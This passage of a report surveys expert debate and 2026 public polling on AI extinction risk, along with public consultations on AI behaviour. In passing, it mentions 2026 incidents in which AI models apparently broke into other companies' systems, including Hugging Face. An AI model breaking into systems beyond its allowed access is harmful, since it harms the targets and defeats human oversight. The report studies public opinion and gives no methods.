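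O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 per cent shared LeCun's view that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But LeCun could be right about language models and still be wrong about the danger, because companies are using these models to do AI research. If the models help people find a better design, their limits may not matter for long. LeCun is also confident because he expects engineers to be able to build safe goals into whatever comes next, but the people giving warnings doubt this.

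Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Companies may invent new methods quickly, but turning them into reliable products takes longer, and people and institutions need longer still to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They prefer policies that help society withstand failures, and fear that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

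O'Donovan and colleagues think their respondents largely see AI in this way, because most worried about how people would use it. That fits the answers to their open question, but fits less well with their finding that 51 per cent considered artificial general intelligence inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also applies less to AI companies themselves, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately.

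In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues, who expect much faster and more dangerous progress. Both sides thought AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, but would stop being normal if companies built and deployed such a system soon. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be able to notice if a company was secretly starting an intelligence explosion. Almost all the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues that year also favoured transparency, but they were divided over red lines.

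## How the public responds and how it has been consulted

Researchers who sign letters or give talks about the dangers of AI hope to change some people's minds, but few studies have checked whether they succeed. The public also hears most warnings together with the events that prompted them, so pollsters can't easily separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the event.

### Before and after a talk

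*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent.

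About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose by one range, from a midpoint of 50 per cent to 70 per cent. The median overstates the change, because the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
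|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them, or because they had less practice at finding weak points in arguments. They also became much more confident in their estimates. The fall among the experts comes from only two people.

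These results are weak evidence about the public in general. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median was already 50 per cent when they arrived, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023. Outside news is unlikely to explain a change within about an hour, but some people may have wanted to please the speaker. There was no control group, and a second audience listening to a sceptic would have shown how much the arguments themselves mattered. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, and Soares leads an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. The pair did not ask people again weeks later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

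Randomised experiments are better evidence because chance decides who sees a message. Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but they did not test the effect of telling people how many experts share a concern. The closest evidence on that comes from other subjects. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Aart van Stekelenburg and co-authors combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, in which some participants read that scientists largely agree. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. It changed their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 55th.

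The effect could be smaller still for AI. Many people don't realise how strongly climate scientists agree, so messages about climate change can correct that mistake. AI researchers are much more divided, as the AI Impacts surveys showed. An honest message would have to include both high and low estimates, and readers could take either as support for what they already thought.

### The polls of autumn 2026

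Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. InfoCom reports that, depending on the country, between 45 and 51 per cent thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause in developing more powerful systems to reduce the risks. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Support for a pause passed half only in Britain, by less than a percentage point, although Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted one.

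In every country surveyed, more than half of respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among Americans the total was 63 per cent. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks this down into 17 per cent who thought destruction almost certain, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* adds that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent none. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", although only 26 per cent had chosen that answer.

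American voters were more divided over what to do. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 per cent wanted a pause and 28 per cent wanted development to continue. Donald Trump's voters were split more evenly, with 44 per cent for a pause and 40 per cent for continuing. Nearly half of them also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks.

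Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 Americans in the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. A week later, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent chose "too quickly" and 8 per cent "too slowly". CBS News ran its own poll the same month and, in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

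In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 per cent of respondents thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent thought they should slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Many people therefore want more caution but not a complete halt, and a poll that offers only "pause" or "continue" can't distinguish between these two positions.

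### How wording changes the answer

Questions about extinction produce an even wider range of results. The figures below, all from the United States, include a survey of registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

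| What people said | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | September 2026 | 63% | The Blaze |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

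These results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it, as people do about house fires. But a campaigner could quote 73 per cent and a sceptic 27 per cent, both from real polls.

People can also say that extinction is likely without making AI a political priority. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Some may have felt they could do nothing about it, and others may have ticked "likely" without having thought about the question before. Extinction also came well behind other dangers in the October poll, in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

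### What had changed since earlier polls

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question. Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run data on AI are rare, and most of the autumn polls asked their questions only once. Quinnipiac's question about everyday life is an exception. The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent. By late September, after the summer's break-ins and the warnings that followed, the share had not risen further and stood at 53 per cent.

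Reuters and Ipsos recorded a small rise in the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society, from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. With a sample of this size, chance alone could produce a change of three points.

Among people who gave an opinion, about the same share thought AI was moving too fast in the September AP-NORC poll as in a March poll by Blue Rose Research (2026). The September figure was 64 per cent, and almost everyone chose one of the three speeds. The March figure was 57 per cent, but that poll let people answer "not sure", and 15 per cent did. Without them, the March figure rises to 67 per cent.

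Many Americans already wanted to slow AI down in 2023. In a YouGov poll that April, days after the pause letter, almost 70 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, according to Reason. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July 72 per cent preferred slowing down and 8 per cent preferred speeding up. In September 2026, 77 per cent of people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. Fewer wanted a pause in the Politico poll or welcomed a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but this doesn't show that support has fallen. Politico's pollsters asked people to weigh a pause against AI's benefits, and almost a third of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or did not answer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) allows a closer comparison with the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development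 to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73 per cent thought safe development more important than staying ahead.

Fear of extinction from AI has fallen as well as risen. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs, although researchers had kept warning the public. YouGov (2025) then reported that concern had risen since March of that year, well before any of the 2026 incidents.

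The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on interviews with mostly the same people in February–March and again in June–July 2026. In the first round, 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 39 per cent in the second, a difference too small to be meaningful. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Nearly all of the second round took place before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in. Interviewing the same people again would show how much their opinions have changed since then.

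Even that would not show why they changed. In September 2026, people were hearing about AI models that had broken into other companies, researchers who feared extinction, rising electricity costs and an election campaign in which data centres were an issue. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), which uses a survey from June, also links young people's growing concern to the fear that AI will take jobs. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, so the warnings reached many people, but the same reports usually described the break-ins too. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to read about the break-ins, a scientist's warning or both.

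Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent saw a marketing strategy. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of its respondents had little or no trust in these leaders. A person can think the executives are sincere and still distrust them, since someone who fears a technology but keeps building it may not seem trustworthy.

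### The deficit model

Scientists often assume that the public disagrees with them because it lacks information. Researchers who study science communication call this the deficit model, and most reject it as a general explanation. If it were right, scientists could settle disagreements by explaining things better. The 2009 AAAI panel reasoned in roughly this way when it thought the public was too afraid of AI and needed reassurance. People who think the public isn't afraid enough can make the same assumption.

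In 2008, Nick Allum and co-authors combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science were slightly more favourable to it. For AI, the pattern depends on what counts as knowledge. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of frequent users. But in the late 2024 YouGov poll, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. Neither result shows that learning about AI changed anyone's mind, because people who dislike AI may avoid using it and people who fear it may read more about it.

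The sociologist Brian Wynne gave the best-known argument against the deficit model in his study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on their hills, and the government stopped them from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, based on research into how caesium behaves in lowland clay. But in the hills' peaty soil, grass kept absorbing the caesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Scientists also suggested grazing the sheep in the valleys, where the farmers knew there was not enough grass. The farmers lacked scientific training, but they knew things about their land that the experts needed and hadn't asked about. The experts' mistakes also gave them good reason to trust later official statements less.

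In 2000 a House of Lords committee recommended that British scientists talk with the public instead of only informing it. Such dialogue can still give science a large role. Americans surveyed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) thought that policy debates about AI should give 57 per cent of their attention to science and 42 per cent to the public's values.

### Seven consultations

The people who shape AI may also see it differently from the public. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public worried more about losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential people saw many benefits and talked more about regulation. Among the influential people, academics and those who were not billionaires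 had views closer to the public's. Moreira and colleagues suspect that some of the talk about regulation is meant to distract from profits, but they can't show this from their data. They took the influential people's views from magazine interviews and asked the public directly, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

Scientific bodies, governments and companies have tried several ways of finding out what people want from AI.

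| Consultation | Who took part | What they considered | What they concluded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, Britain, 2017 | 978 people in a survey, and smaller groups in longer discussions | Uses of machine learning in areas such as health, policing and marketing | Their support depended on the particular use and who would benefit | The Society used the findings in its own report |
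| Citizens' juries for the data protection regulator, Britain, 2019 | 36 people in two juries, for five days each | Whether AI should explain its decisions if this makes it less accurate | Accuracy matters more in medicine, and explanations matter more in hiring and criminal justice | The regulator used the findings in its guidance for organisations |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot's behaviour | A set of principles that overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own | Anthropic later added one principle, on disability rights |
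| OpenAI's grants for "democratic inputs", 2023 | Ten teams, each with $100,000, and the people they consulted | Ways for the public to help decide how AI behaves | Ten trial methods, with no single set of rules | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
| Online assembly, Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 people | What to do about deepfakes and fraudulent advertising | Online platforms should verify advertisers and share liability for fraud | The legislature passed similar rules that July |
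| Citizens' panel on AI, Belgium, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot, over three weekends | The role of AI in the European Union | Nine messages for European leaders | No clear effect on a particular decision |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Which answers to contested questions a chatbot should give | They mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules | OpenAI changed some of the rules |

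The Royal Society's dialogue shows that people can have useful opinions without technical vocabulary. Only 9 per cent of those surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", but most knew of something that used it, such as computers that recognise speech. In the longer discussions, people mainly feared that the technology would harm them, replace them, treat them impersonally or restrict their choices. They rarely judged machine learning as a whole, and wanted to know who was using it and why. A poll question about whether AI is good or bad doesn't capture those concerns.

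Members of the citizens' juries cared less about getting an explanation from an AI system when it was diagnosing a stroke, where a wrong answer could be fatal, than when it was choosing whom to interview for a job. An unsuccessful applicant needs to know what to improve, or whether the decision was unfair. This finding might have surprised specialists, many of whom assumed that people would always want explanations from AI. The jurors' answer was easy to use because the question was narrow and the regulator was already writing guidance on it.

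Taiwan's assembly had similar advantages. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected participants from those who volunteered. The participants discussed possible measures in small groups online, on a Stanford University platform that Moreira and colleagues also describe. The legislature then passed a law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers. The assembly was probably not the only cause, since fraudulent advertising was already a serious public problem and politicians wanted to act. But the participants had recommended something the government could do within months.

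The Belgian panel had much less chance to influence the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, because it first met in February 2024, two months after negotiators had agreed on the law's contents. As in Collingridge's dilemma, organisers who consult the public early have to ask about technology that people have not yet experienced, while those who wait may find that officials have already decided.

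### When a company asks the public

Anthropic tested whether a company could train an AI model on rules the public had written. It already gave its models a "constitution", a list of principles to follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, so organisers can look for statements with support from every group. This reduces the danger of "the tyranny of the majority", which Moreira and colleagues describe as a problem for such projects.

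Anthropic's researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, turned the most widely supported of the rest into principles and trained a model on them. For comparison, they trained a second model on the company's own constitution. The public's principles emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. A company can therefore use public input without making its model noticeably worse. However, Anthropic chose the subject, edited the results and decided what to do with them. It kept its own constitution and, by the time it released Claude 3 in 2024, had added only one principle from the project.

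OpenAI said from the start that its 2023 grants would not produce binding decisions, at least for the time being. In its 2025 survey, people ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. The survey used public input more directly than the grants had, but OpenAI still made the final decisions. Participants also had little chance to raise a different problem, because they were responding to answers OpenAI had provided.

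Both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether they should build more powerful models or how quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders meant this larger decision when he complained in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid the question, since the answer could cost them far more than a new rule for a chatbot.

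The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in". A poll alone would be a poor test of public buy-in because the result could depend heavily on the wording. A citizens' assembly could hear from both worried and sceptical researchers, spend several days on the question and explain its answer. It would still need a government that had agreed in advance to respond, and a law that companies had to follow.
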